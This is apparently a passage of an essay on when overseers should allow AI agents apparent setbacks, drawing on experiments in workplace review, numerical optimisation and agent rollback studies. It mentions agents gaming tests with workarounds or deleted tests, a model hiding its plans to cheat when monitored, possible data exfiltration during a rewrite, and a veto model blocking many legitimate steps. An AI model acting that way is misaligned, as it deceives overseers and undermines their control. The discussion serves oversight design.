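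Understanding still has value of its own, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show it separately. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names.

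The STOC rule requires that at least one author can explain the finished result, but it doesn't restrict how they reach it. Authors can spend months on failed approaches or let an AI system find a proof by steps that nobody would have approved. The rule can still exclude a correct proof that none of its authors understands. It also works only because a bad step in an unfinished proof harms nobody. A coding agent that deletes the old storage module from a live system can't wait until the end to explain why, because the deletion could do harm immediately.

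## What happens when people's work is reviewed step by step?

Employers, funders and investors judged unfinished work long before AI developers did. Grant panels ask for results after a few years, supervisors watch work on the factory floor, and auditors check whether staff followed a sound method. The clearest evidence that people give up good plans that show little progress at first comes from reviews of early results, and even there the loss depends on what happens to the person under review if the results are bad.

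### Paying for early results

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a simulated lemonade stand. In each of 20 periods, a participant chose the stand's location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content, then saw the profit. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district. This was good advice for that location, but the manager had never tried another.

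The most profitable strategy was to sell sweet pink lemonade cheaply near the school. Someone who moved there had to make large changes to at least two other choices before earning as much as they had with the old strategy. Finding the best strategy therefore usually meant accepting lower earnings for some periods first.

Ederer and Manso assigned participants at random to different pay schemes. Profits are in francs, the laboratory's currency, worth one cent each.

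| Pay | Participants | Chose a new location in the first ten periods | Sold at the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 46 | 51% | 40% | 96 |
| Half the profits from the last ten periods | 47 | 82% | 80% | 111 |

The last scheme did best because early failures did not reduce participants' pay and later success raised it. People on a fixed wage could also fail without losing pay, but they had less reason to be careful. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last ten periods. The extra exploration also did little to reduce the stands' early profits, which were similar on average under all three schemes in the first ten periods.

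The poor result for people paid from all 20 periods is harder to explain. Their pay increased with the stand's total profit, so a later gain could make up for an early loss, as for a learner that adds up its rewards. Anyone who cared only about the expected total should have explored whenever it was worthwhile. But the more risk-averse participants explored less under this scheme. Ederer and Manso also suggest that people may have been too pessimistic about what they would find, and they warn that the differences linked to risk aversion could reflect some other trait.

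Two more groups got the third pay scheme with a review added. The experiment ended for participants whose profits over the first ten periods came to less than 800 francs. In one of the groups, participants who failed the review received 250 francs in compensation. Participants without compensation chose a new location in only 47% of the first ten periods, compared with 59% for those offered it. Among participants who passed the review, 45% of those without compensation and 65% of those offered it finished at the school.

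These last two figures leave out everyone who failed the review, so they overstate the benefit of compensation. When Ederer and Manso included all participants and compared where they were selling after ten periods, the difference between the two groups was no longer significant. The threat still reduced the chance of finding the school.

Ederer and Manso say that the harm from the threat also depends crucially on the passing threshold, which they set at 800 francs because people could earn that much without leaving the business district. If the old strategy had earned too little to pass, the same review would have given people a reason to explore. A demand for progress discourages detours most when doing nothing new is enough to pass. For example, a coding agent could pass each review by keeping all 100 tests passing, without ever building the feature.

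People might also have taken the pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other participants two schemes, one paying half of all profits and the other half of only the later profits, and had them roll a die to decide which they got. Of those who got the later-profits scheme, 69% ended at the school. The experiment took about an hour and paid $24 on average, so it is weak evidence about careers. The AEA RCT Registry still listed a replication, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, as ongoing, with a planned end date of April 2026.

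### Scientists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, with scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerated early failure and let its scientists change direction. The NIH had shorter review cycles, asked for defined results, and was less forgiving when deciding whether to renew grants.

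The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 others who had won early-career prizes. According to Nintil, a blog that examined the study in detail, the study estimated that HHMI support raised the number of articles by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The support also led to 35% more flops, meaning articles with fewer citations, adjusted for age, than any the scientist had written before the appointment.

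The HHMI scientists' keywords became more novel and a wider range of journals cited their work, which suggests that they explored more. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the flops as a sign that the scientists took more risks, but this is weaker evidence. Flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of articles that failed seems to have changed little.

The 96% estimate probably overstates the effect of patience. HHMI looks for people who already stand out, and before their appointment its scientists had on average 2.28 times as many articles in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers they had 2.65 times as many. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled HHMI's and looked at changes over time, but they could adjust only for differences that appeared in their data. HHMI's judges interviewed candidates and may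 have seen promise that publication records don't show.

HHMI gave its scientists generous funding, more freedom and a longer horizon all at once, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from less frequent review. The contrast with the NIH has since narrowed. Nintil points out that NIH research grants now usually run for about five years.

HHMI still reviewed its scientists. According to Nintil, it renewed more than 80% of them when their terms ended and gave the rest two years of funding to wind down. Azoulay and colleagues found that the first review was lenient and gave more weight to whether a scientist had started risky new projects than to achievements, while the second depended more on performance. This resembles the best pay scheme at the lemonade stand, which was not based on results from the first half.

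### Improvements that lower output first

Some setbacks come from taking time away from production to make future work easier. When staff stop work to maintain machines or trace the cause of defects, output falls immediately and the benefits arrive later. Skipping the maintenance raises output immediately, but the machines break down later. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, use this delay to explain why companies struggle to sustain improvement programmes.

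Suppose a team makes 40 units a week, then starts spending a fifth of its time improving its methods. Output drops to 32 units, but each week of improvement makes the remaining hours 2% more productive. Weekly output doesn't pass 40 again until week 13. In the first quarter, the team makes about 470 units instead of 520, or 10% fewer. In the second, it makes about 608, or 17% more than it would have made without the change. Over the half-year, it makes almost 4% more.

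A manager who reviews output every quarter therefore sees a setback, while one who reviews it every six months sees a gain. If the first manager cancels the programme after 13 weeks, the team keeps its better methods and gets its time back, so output rises to about 52 units a week. The manager may credit the cancellation for that rise and refuse the next programme.

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how managers can come to believe that such cancellations work. A manager who sees low output blames lazy staff and demands more. The staff skip maintenance to meet the demand, and output rises, which seems to prove the manager right. When the skipped maintenance later lowers output, the manager blames laziness again and applies more pressure. Repenning and Sterman developed this account from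 one company's attempts to improve two of its core processes, so it shows how the trap can arise but not how common it is.

### How often should a company report?

Public companies face a version of the quarterly review when they report their results to investors. The United States moved from annual to half-yearly to quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and different companies changed at different times. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared companies that began to report more often with companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same during that period, and found that investment fell substantially in the first group.

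Kraft and colleagues concluded that short-sighted management fitted the evidence on lower investment better than a beneficial cut in wasteful spending did. Fu, Kraft and colleagues (2020) used a similar comparison in *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* and found that more frequent reporting also reduced innovation, measured by patents.

Britain, which required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, had a different experience. In *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (2017), Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant effect on investment from starting or stopping quarterly reports. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing them by the end of 2015.

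The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The British rule let companies describe a quarter mostly in words, without full accounts, so investors had fewer figures to punish them for. The few companies that later stopped reporting quarterly chose to do so, so they may not be typical of the rest. The American evidence covers a stronger requirement, but it is more than half a century old, and companies may have invested less for other reasons at the same time. Together, the studies suggest that frequent reports can discourage investment when they give investors hard figures, but not that every extra report does.

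On 5 May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a change in the other direction, which would let public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) still lists this as a proposed rule, and SEC staff met outside lawyers about it as late as 24 November, according to the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting*.

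An accounting professor counted more than 170,000 original letters the SEC had received by 8 August and found that 99.5% opposed its proposal to let companies report half-yearly, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that the proposal only gives companies a choice and that many critics had misunderstood it, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). He has also argued that half-yearly reporting caused no significant problems in Britain, as Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026) reports. A group of Wharton professors argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

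The letters show that many people want frequent information, but they don't establish whether it makes managers short-sighted. One comment letter, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites a survey in which 85% of investors thought executives' incentives and pay mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. Investors have an interest in keeping the reports, but the lemonade stand gives their answer some support. Everyone there saw their profit after every period, yet their behaviour still varied with how early profits affected their pay.

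### Watching people work

A supervisor can also judge the work itself, before there are any results. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat models an expert who wants to seem able. Prat distinguishes information about the expert's action from information about its consequences. If an observer sees the action, the expert may ignore useful private knowledge and do whatever an able expert would most likely do.

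Suppose an engineer has to recommend either patching a storage module or replacing it. Patching is right in 60% of cases and replacing in 40%. Half of all engineers are able and always see which is right, while the other half have hunches no better than a coin toss. No engineer knows which half they belong to. If everyone follows their own judgement, 75% of recommendations are right. An engineer who favours replacement should recommend it, because that judgement is right two times in three.

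Now suppose a manager rates the engineer as soon as they see the recommendation. Able engineers favour replacement 40% of the time and the others 50% of the time. A manager who expects honest advice therefore lowers the estimated chance that an engineer is able from 50% to 44% on hearing "replace", and raises it to 55% on hearing "patch". Engineers who care about their reputation then all recommend patching. Their advice is right only 60% of the time, and the manager can no longer use it to judge who is able.

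If the manager instead sees only whether the chosen repair worked, all the engineers go back to following their own judgement, because being right is the best way to look able. Able engineers always succeed and the others succeed half the time, so the manager's estimate of the chance that an engineer is able rises to 67% after a success and falls to zero after a failure.

In this example, the manager could also see both the recommendation and the result without doing harm, because a successful replacement is just as good a sign of ability as a successful patch. The harm comes from judging the choice before its result is known. In Prat's general model, however, one choice can be so strongly associated with able people that the observer gains by promising not to look at the action at all. He also finds that observing actions and observing consequences can complement each other, so his argument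 does not support hiding actions in every case.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) tested how being watched affected workers at a large mobile-phone factory in China. Students who worked undercover on the assembly lines found that workers had invented faster ways to do their jobs but hid them from managers. When a manager came near, workers switched back to the official method, because explaining an unofficial one took time and could get them into trouble.

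Bernstein then hung curtains around a few randomly chosen lines. Managers could no longer watch these lines from the floor, though the factory still measured their output. Production of working phones rose by roughly 10–15% compared with the other lines, and the gain lasted for months. Behind the curtain, workers could try small changes together and swap tasks when one of them fell behind.

The experiment covered only a few lines in a single factory, and the curtains did more than block the managers' view. They also cut out distractions and may have made each group feel more like a team. The workers' improvements were quick to test, and a bad one lost the factory a few phones. A curtain around people who handle dangerous chemicals would be harder to defend.

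### Answering for the method

A reviewer who doesn't want to punish bad luck can ask people to justify their method. Psychologists call this process accountability, and contrast it with outcome accountability, which holds people responsible only for results. *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) reports two experiments in which people made judgements under one kind of accountability or the other. People's judgement improved when they expected to explain their method, but expecting to be assessed on results didn't help and in some respects made it worse.

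Later research found limits to this advantage. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, had people learn to predict a result from several clues. Process accountability led to better predictions when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the result, but not when the effect of one clue depended on another. De Langhe and colleagues explain that people who must justify themselves analyse the clues one by one, which works only if the clues can be understood separately.

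A detour has the second structure. Removing the old storage module is harmful alone but valuable when followed by the conversion, so reviewers can't value the two steps separately and add the results. The participants judged sets of clues, not plans, so the experiments don't show that process accountability makes people reject detours. They do suggest that asking people for reasons helps least when a step's value depends heavily on the other steps.

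Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, tested accountability over a longer period, in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable for accuracy, for their method or for both. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for method, and their lead grew over time. But those accountable for method shared more useful knowledge, which helped others who read their explanations. Accountability for both gave some of each benefit.

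The length of the tournament may explain why its result differs from the 1996 result. Over ten months, forecasters could see which habits worked and drop the rest, even if the habits that worked were hard to defend in advance. In a short experiment, a demand for good results puts people under pressure but gives them little chance to learn. An organisation that can check results many times can let people use methods that its reviewers wouldn't have chosen. If it makes a decision only once a decade, its reviewers have little to judge besides the method.

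### What review prevents

All these drawbacks have to be weighed against the harm done when people persist with bad plans. Psychologists call this persistence escalation of commitment. In an experiment reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked some business students to choose which division of a company should receive research money, and told others that someone else had already chosen. When students learned that the chosen division had done badly, those who had chosen it themselves gave it more new money than those who had inherited the choice.

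*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) tested ways to reduce people's commitment to a failing choice. Participants divided a marketing budget between beer products after an earlier choice had turned out badly. They gave less to the losing product if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision rather than on how the product sold. People judged only on the result may keep spending in the hope of improving it, without the reasons they would need to justify the decision itself. Setting a minimum target in advance and making failure less threatening also reduced commitment.

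The products in these experiments existed only on paper, so nobody could find out whether the extra money would have saved them. Someone who keeps funding a struggling product may be wasting money, or may be partway through a setback that a good plan requires. The experiments therefore can't show how often persistence is a mistake, though they do show that responsibility for the first decision sways the second, which is a bias whether or not persisting is the right choice.

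Funders can limit their losses by paying in stages. Suppose a fund backs ten projects, each costing $1 million to start and another $4 million to finish. One of them will succeed and return $40 million. If the fund finishes all ten, it spends $50 million and loses $10 million. Now suppose a review after the first stage stops six of the nine bad projects but has a one-in-four chance of stopping the good one. On average, the fund then spends $25 million, gets back $30 million, and makes a profit of $5 million.

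The review is therefore worth having even though it sometimes stops the best project. The fund makes money as long as the chance of that stays below about 39%, but the chance could be much higher if good projects usually start badly. If the review always stopped the good project, the fund would lose $22 million, more than twice what it would lose without any review.

Venture capitalists use staging in this way. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies and found that investors checked more often on those in industries with more research and fewer physical assets. Early results are hardest to interpret in these businesses, but investors also have the least to recover if managers waste the money. The study shows where investors find review valuable, but not how many good companies the reviews ended.

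Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), whose model Nintil describes, go further and recommend funding many scientific projects and stopping most of them early. Nintil objects that the model assumes early review doesn't change which projects scientists propose. Scientists who expect an early review may never propose a project that needs years to show promise, and a funder who looked only at rejected projects would not see that good plans had been lost.

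### Which of these effects would an AI system share?

Some of the results depend on arithmetic and would hold for any worker. A review that ends every plan whose early results fall below a bar will do so whether a person or a model is carrying out the plan. The improvement example also applies to a coding agent that spends a fifth of its computing time tidying the program it maintains. If its owner counts only the features delivered this month, the tidying looks like a loss.

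The results that depend on careers are less likely to carry over to language models. An HHMI scientist can take risks partly because a failed project won't end their employment, and an executive may cut research to protect a bonus, but a language model has no job or pay to protect. If training rewards a model for the total result, it should also learn to take gambles that raise the average result, whereas many people at the lemonade stand preferred to play safe. Models may have picked up some caution from the human writing they learn from, but none of these studies tested that.

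Prat's expert conforms to protect a reputation, which may not motivate a model. But training a model on an overseer's approval can reward conformity directly, which is part of Byrnes's worry about MONA.

Prat's remedy would be to judge the results, but an expert in Prat's model can't fake a good result. MONA is meant for agents that can, so it rules out judging results. The case for judging results is strong when an independent test of them is hard to fool, as with a machine-checked proof. An overseer may have to accept some conformity if the agent can influence the test.

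The factory workers hid useful improvements, while the coding model learned to hide its plans to cheat when Baker and colleagues penalised it for revealing them. In both cases, what observers saw could have consequences for those being observed. AI developers can read a model's reasoning without letting it affect training, as Baker and colleagues recommend, but a worker can't be sure that a manager who sees an unofficial method will ignore it.

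The overseers of AI systems are often people, and their habits affect their decisions. Someone who approved the replacement of the storage module may keep approving repairs long after the rewrite has gone wrong, because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A new overseer would find it easier to stop, but might also restore the old module when the conversion was nearly finished. An impatient overseer who saw 40 failing tests might order the agent to get them passing by the end of the day. The agent could do that with 40 quick workarounds, and the overseer would conclude that the pressure had worked.

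## When should an apparent setback be allowed, and by what rule?

An overseer who sees 40 failing tests usually can't tell whether the rewrite will succeed. She can still decide sensibly if she has a rough idea of the odds and of what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the step serves a good plan, G the gain if it does, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of checking how the plan turns out. G and L are both relative to refusing the step, so G is small if the agent has another good route. The overseer should allow the step if

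p × G > (1 − p) × L + c.

Suppose p is 10% and G is 50, so the expected gain is 5. If a failed rewrite means a loss of 4, because someone has to restore a backup and the agent loses an afternoon's work, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. The overseer should allow the step as long as the burden of checking is less than 1.4. If a failed rewrite means a loss of 100, because it corrupts customers' records, the expected loss is 90 and she should refuse.

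The step needs at least a 7.4% chance of success in the first case and 67% in the second, ignoring the effort of checking. An overseer who requires the same confidence every time will block experiments whose failure would do little harm, approve dangerous ones, or both.

### Irreversible steps and hostile plans

The loss is only 4 in the first case because someone can undo the damage. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a theory that grades each of an agent's actions by whether it can be undone. An action can be idempotent (repeating it has no further effect), reversible, compensable or irreversible. Charging a customer is compensable, since a refund makes up for it, while sending private records to a stranger is irreversible.

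Waiting is also more valuable when a step can't be undone. Suppose the agent could give up 4 to test the rewrite on a copy of the program first, and the test would reliably show whether the plan works. Testing first is worth 0.1 × 50 − 4, or 1. If failure loses 4, going straight ahead is worth 5 − 3.6, or 1.4, so the test isn't worthwhile. If failure loses 100, going straight ahead is worth 5 − 90, or −85, so the overseer should insist on the test.

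The rule treats p as fixed, but p can fall once an agent learns what the overseer accepts. Suppose that 10 of 100 similar-looking proposals are good and gain 50 each, while the other 90 lose 4 each. Allowing them all gains 500 and loses 360. If training teaches the agent to add 35 bad proposals that look just as promising, the loss rises to 500 and cancels the gain. An agent that searches for weaknesses will also favour steps that do far more damage than the overseer expects. With such an agent, a hard limit on the damage, such as giving it access only to a copy of the data, is more useful than a careful estimate of p.

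More evidence doesn't help if the overseer's estimates are too optimistic. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulates agents that propose updates to themselves. With a simple acceptance rule and an accurate evaluator, none of 3,000 simulated campaigns was harmful. When the evaluator's optimism rose to 0.25 on the simulation's scale, 2,997 were harmful, and sixteen times as much data made no difference.

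### A good step that every score rejects

Specialists in numerical optimisation, who write algorithms that improve a solution step by step, have worked on rules for accepting setbacks since around 1980. One of their standard examples comes from the mathematician M. J. D. Powell. The task is to minimise the objective

2(x² + y² − 1) − x

using only points on the unit circle, where x² + y² = 1. On the circle the first term is zero, so the best point is the one with the largest x, which is (1, 0).

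Suppose the algorithm is on the circle at an angle of θ = 0.1 radians, at about (0.995, 0.100). The standard step, (sin²θ, −sin θ cos θ), is about (0.010, −0.099) and leads to (1.005, 0.0005). This cuts the distance to the solution from 0.100 to 0.005. But the step is straight and the circle curves, so the new point lies slightly outside the circle. The constraint violation, x² + y² − 1, rises from 0 to 0.010. The objective includes twice this violation, so it gets worse too.

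Algorithms often combine the two measures into a single score. In this table, the score is the objective plus twice the violation, and lower numbers are better in every column.

| Position | Distance to the solution | Objective | Violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | −0.9950 | 0 | −0.9950 |
| After one standard step | 0.005 | −0.9850 | 0.0100 | −0.9651 |
| After two standard steps | 0.00001 | −1.0000 | 0.00002 | −0.9999 |

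No other weighting would make the first step acceptable, because both parts of the score get worse. The same thing happens from any other angle near the solution, however small. This is called the Maratos effect, after N. Maratos, who described it in a 1978 thesis.

An algorithm that rejects a step usually tries a shorter one in the same direction. Here the score improves only if the step is less than a quarter of the standard length, which leaves the algorithm at least 0.075 from the solution. The algorithm still eventually reaches the solution, so a ban on setbacks slows it down. In the single stack of blocks, there is no smaller first move to try, so the same ban makes the goal unreachable.

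### Looking back, or allowing a trial run

One remedy is to compare each new score with the worst of the last few scores. Grippo, Lampariello and Lucidi (1986), in *A Nonmonotone Linesearch Technique for Newton's Method*, proposed such a rule and reported that it could save considerable computation. If the algorithm in Powell's example had recently been at an angle of 0.3, where the score is −0.955, the standard step to −0.965 would pass.

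The rule allows no drop at the start, when the current score is the only one in memory, so it would block the first move from the single stack of blocks. It would also block the software rewrite if all 100 tests had been passing for months, because the worst recent count would be 100. An agent can lose recent gains under this rule, but it can't fall below its lowest recent score.

Zhang and Hager (2004) list further drawbacks in *A Nonmonotone Line Search Technique and Its Application to Unconstrained Optimization*. Results can depend heavily on M, the number of scores in memory, and no fixed M is always enough. They cite an example by Yu-Hong Dai in which an algorithm makes enormous gains at steps 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, and none in between. The stretches without gain grow longer, so eventually all the scores in memory are equal and the rule rejects the next step, even though the algorithm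 is approaching the solution very fast.

Zhang and Hager compared each new score with a weighted average of all past scores instead of the worst recent one. On 80 test problems, their rule needed fewer evaluations on average than either the rule of Grippo and colleagues or one that allowed no setbacks. They got their best results by being lenient far from the solution and stricter close to it.

*The watchdog technique for forcing convergence in algorithms for constrained optimization* (Chamberlain, Powell and colleagues, 1982) introduced a method that lets an algorithm take a standard step even if the score gets worse. The algorithm saves its starting point, and if the score hasn't improved enough on the starting score within a set number of steps, it goes back and takes a shorter step. In Powell's example, where lower scores are better, the score starts at −0.9950 and reaches −0.9999 on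 the second step, so the algorithm never has to go back. Common limits in practice are five or eight steps.

The watchdog technique would allow the four moves from the single stack of blocks, where the number of goals met runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, if its limit is at least four moves. It retreats only when a trial has failed, whereas VGB, the text-writing algorithm, deletes steps at random. The watchdog technique can retreat easily because it has only changed some numbers and can store the old ones, but overseers of agents that act in the world can't assume that retreating will be as easy.

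### Approving whole plans

Optimisers can also calculate a correction in advance and evaluate it together with the step. In Powell's example, adding a small correction back towards the circle brings the score to −0.9999 before the algorithm accepts or rejects the step. An overseer can do the same by approving a whole plan, or by treating a fixed sequence of actions (a "macro-operator" in planning research) as one step.

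Tadepalli and Natarajan, in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, used Korf's macro-operators, which are sequences of moves, to solve the Eight Puzzle, where a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid. The program places the tiles in a fixed order, using one macro-operator for each. A macro-operator may move tiles that the program has already placed, but it puts them back before it ends. The program learned its macro-operators from solved puzzles, and after 40 examples it could solve 98.7% of new ones on average. An overseer who measured progress along the fixed order after each macro-operator would never see a setback. A count of all correctly placed tiles could still fall, because a macro-operator may displace a later tile that happened to be in the right place.

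Longer steps help only if they end in the right places. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (Allen, Katz and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Rubik's Cube with a search program that measured progress by counting wrong stickers. A single turn moves 20 of the 48 stickers that can move. Using only single turns, the program solved none of 100 scrambled cubes within 2 million simulated positions. When the researchers added 576 sequences of turns, chosen because they left few stickers changed at the end, the program solved all 100, after about 171,000 positions on average.

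With random sequences of the same length, the program again solved nothing, and its best positions had about 16 wrong stickers, compared with 12 when it used only single turns. So a step should start and end at points where the work is intact. In the software rewrite, "replace the module and convert everything that uses it" is a good step because it starts and ends with 100 passing tests. "Replace the module and convert half the program" is longer than a single edit but no easier to judge.

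Allen and colleagues' method produced long solutions, averaging 378 turns, while human speed-solvers need about 60. In a warehouse problem, one of the eight domains they tested, adding the sequences also lowered the share of problems solved from 74% to 60%.

Whole-plan approval allows any setback that the agent foresees and can justify to the overseer. It doesn't allow a setback that becomes necessary halfway through unless the agent can submit a revised plan. It also leaves room for abuse within the plan, as do the larger steps that the MONA paper recommends. An agent could copy customers' data to an outside server during the rewrite and still finish with 100 passing tests.

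People already use this arrangement with AI agents, and Anthropic's coding agent offers it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on six everyday tasks such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. Letting people edit a flawed plan could improve the result. In some tasks, though, people's edits made the plan worse. Plans that sounded plausible but were wrong also misled people into trusting the agent. A better model would write fewer wrong plans, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

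### Allowing a limited loss

The overseer could instead let the agent fall a set distance below its best result so far. An allowance of 40 tests would permit the rewrite, and an allowance of one goal would permit the four-move solution to the blocks problem. The agent doesn't have to explain anything or know in advance that it will need the allowance. But this rule still forbids any plan that needs a deeper setback, however good the plan is.

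The total loss a rule allows depends on which earlier count each loss is measured from. If each step may pass five fewer tests than the step before, eight steps can take the program from 100 passing tests to 60, and the agent can keep going down. Measuring from the best count so far caps the total loss, but the agent could still leave the program at the lowest allowed count indefinitely, so the overseer also needs to set a deadline for recovery. She might also follow Zhang and Hager by tolerating many failing tests early in a project and very few in the week before release.

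An allowance also limits only what the overseer measures. Deleting the backups breaks no tests, so the agent could delete them without using any of its allowance, and the loss from the next failure would then be far greater than 4.

There is little direct evidence on how this arrangement works for AI agents. *Don't be so Monotone* (2023) applies a version of Zhang and Hager's rule to training modern neural networks, but each step there adjusts the network's internal numbers rather than acting in the world. STRATUS, a 2025 system of agents that operate cloud services, has a safety property called transactional no-regression which, judging by its name, is meant to prevent a net loss over a whole group of actions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likens this property to a rollback mechanism and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test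 environments. Nobody seems to have compared different loss allowances for language-model agents.

### Declaring a setback in advance

A stricter rule could be based on the watchdog technique. Before replacing the module, the agent declares that about 40 of the 100 tests will fail and that all of them will pass again within 30 steps. It also saves a copy of everything it is about to change. If the tests don't all pass by the deadline, the system restores the copy automatically.

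The agent can make this declaration at any time, so the arrangement also allows setbacks discovered halfway through, as when a robot finds it has to remove the wing. It suits plans with a predictable recovery. If a research project might succeed next month or in three years, the agent can't give a useful date, and the overseer would have to judge the project in some other way.

The first weakness of an expected-value rule is that it relies on the agent's forecast, which can be far too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. If success gains 50 and failure loses 100, a true 77% chance would justify the step, because the expected gain is 38.5 and the expected loss is 23. At 22%, the expected gain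 is 11 and the expected loss is 78, but an overseer who believed the agent would still approve the step.

The agent's estimates of its own success were best calibrated when the researchers told it to look for bugs. An overseer can also record past forecasts and use the agent's actual success rate instead of the one it states. For this, the agent should forecast the final result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses forecasts of the final result because long tasks have many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step is "correct".

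The agent could also meet the deadline dishonestly, by deleting the failing tests or adding 40 quick workarounds. The overseer can choose the tests in advance and keep them where the agent can't edit them, though that won't catch every workaround. People who approved a plan are often reluctant to end it, so they may keep extending the deadline. Automatic restoration helps prevent this.

Developers have tested restore points with AI agents, but not the complete bargain. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 82 long engineering tasks and a tool for returning to an earlier point. The tool restored the files and the agent's record of the conversation, and added a note on what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

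| What the agent could do after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from where it was | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a small model able to veto each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Return to a point of its choice, with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the files. An agent that could only continue tried to recreate them and got the contents wrong. An agent that could only start again lost its finished repairs each time and failed in 26 attempts. An agent with restore points went back to just before the mistake, kept the repairs and completed the task.

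When the agent's memory was restored but the files were not, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than when it simply continued. The benefit of restore points also varies with the task. On another set of 89 tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, they raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four tasks.

The veto in the third row was meant to stop harmful actions, and the small model was told not to block a step merely because it was inefficient or might fail. GPT-5.4 still completed little more than half as many tasks with the veto as without it. Some of the blocks were right. One stopped the agent from altering a reference file that the task told it to leave alone. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many blocks were mistaken, but the result shows how much a weak overseer with a veto can reduce the number of tasks a strong agent completes.

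All 82 tasks can be solved without ever going back, so the experiment shows that restore points help agents recover from mistakes, but not that they make overseers more willing to allow necessary setbacks. The agents also gave no forecast and had no deadline for returning. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) comes a little closer, with a tool that requires the agent to give a concrete reason for abandoning a path, though not for starting down it.

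### When the restore point doesn't restore everything

Zhuang and colleagues' system restores files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests or changes to outside services, so it can't unsend an email. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects such as payments and deletions is rarer still.

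*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that tries to make both local and remote changes reversible. It saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment. If the agent goes back, the system carries out those actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

Agents often handle this kind of recovery badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an outside service carries out a request but its confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent renewing a $1,200 subscription sees an error and may charge the customer again. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. On tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that just tried again produced duplicate effects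 in 53.3% of trials.

The main experiment used two small, old models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial ones. The outside service can provide part of the remedy. Agents recovered every time when the payment service could recognise and ignore a repeated request. An overseer should therefore test a restore procedure before relying on it in the decision rule. If the restore fails half the time and a failed restore causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is about 52 rather than 4, and the step that deserved approval at 10% no longer does.

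### Checking results at milestones

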